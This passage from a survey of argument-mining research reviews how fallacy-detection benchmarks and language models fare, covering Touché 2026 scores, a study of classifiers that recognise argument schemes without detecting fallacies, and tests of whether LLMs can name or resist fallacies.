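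In the Touché (2026) results, the best system working from the original comments scored 0.807 in macro F1 for telling fallacies from other arguments. The best score for identifying which of eight types a known fallacy belonged to was 0.859. The organisers also rewrote the comments, knowing the answers, and the best scores on that version were 0.957 and 0.991. In the rewritten version, for example, the Honda owner says that two cars are "all the proof anyone needs". A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.884 and 0.954 on the rewritten comments because, as with ARCT, the editing had left clues in the wording. High scores on that version are therefore little evidence that a system can judge warrants.

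Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, tested whether fallacy detectors respond to anything beyond an argument's pattern. They had a language model write acceptable arguments that used the same patterns as known fallacies but answered the critical question. A classifier fine-tuned on news comments wrongly flagged 58.9% of these arguments as fallacies, compared with 16.6% of the acceptable comments in its usual test.

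Three annotators checked 72 of the new arguments, and 67 passed. Their agreement was 0.69 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa but more reliable when nearly all the answers are the same. The researchers had also hidden eight real fallacies among the arguments. Two annotators caught seven of them, and the third caught six. The classifier still flagged 30 of the 53 news-comment arguments that the annotators had confirmed as acceptable.

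As a control, the researchers generated arguments on the same topics that used a different pattern. The classifier labelled 85.9% of these with the fallacy matching their new pattern and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. Singh and colleagues conclude that it had learned which pattern an argument uses, but not whether the argument uses it correctly. This may be slightly too strong, because the classifier passed 41% of the arguments that had been screened for answering their critical question, but only 6.5% of the control arguments, which had not been screened. It may therefore have learned a little about when a pattern works.

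Current language models showed a weaker version of the same tendency. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to name a type of fallacy or answer "none", it flagged 37.6% of the new arguments and 24.1% of the ordinary acceptable comments. But when it only had to classify each text as fallacious or not, it flagged the new arguments 7.7 percentage points less often than the ordinary comments. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped the models apply the critical questions, but the researchers ran them without it.

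### Naming a fallacy and resisting one

A model's ability to name the exact fault in an argument is hard to test fairly. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025), in *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, asked GPT models which of ten rules of discussion an argument broke. One rule, which is directly relevant to warrants, forbids distorting a premise that the other person left unsaid. Only four of the 86 textbook-style arguments broke it. GPT-4o got none of the four right without a worked example and all four with one.

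Across all 86 arguments, a worked example raised the model's accuracy from 13% to 86%. In the prompts that Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz print, though, the example breaks the same rule as the argument being tested, so the model could repeat the rule's name. With two examples, it scored only 23% on arguments from another collection. The researchers required a correct explanation as well as the right rule, which may partly explain the low scores.

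Researchers have also tested whether a model changes its position in response to a bad argument. In 2023, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues staged debates about claims from the data behind ARCT for *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*. Fallacious arguments wrongly convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often than logical ones did, and GPT-4 69% more often. But the instructions for writing fallacies also allowed false information, so a model could have reasoned sensibly from false facts. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) reports that larger models resist fallacies better, although GPT-4 was still prone to accepting appeals to invented authorities.

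A better test would pair each fallacy with an acceptable argument that uses the same pattern. A detector that relied only on the pattern would give both arguments the same verdict and score exactly 50%, just as a model that ignores the claim does on the negated-claim test set. Unlike picking the intended warrant, a high score on this test would show that a model can tell when a warrant applies. The test would also need to supply the relevant facts, because a model that can tell when to trust an expert could still fail if it lacks information about the climatologist.
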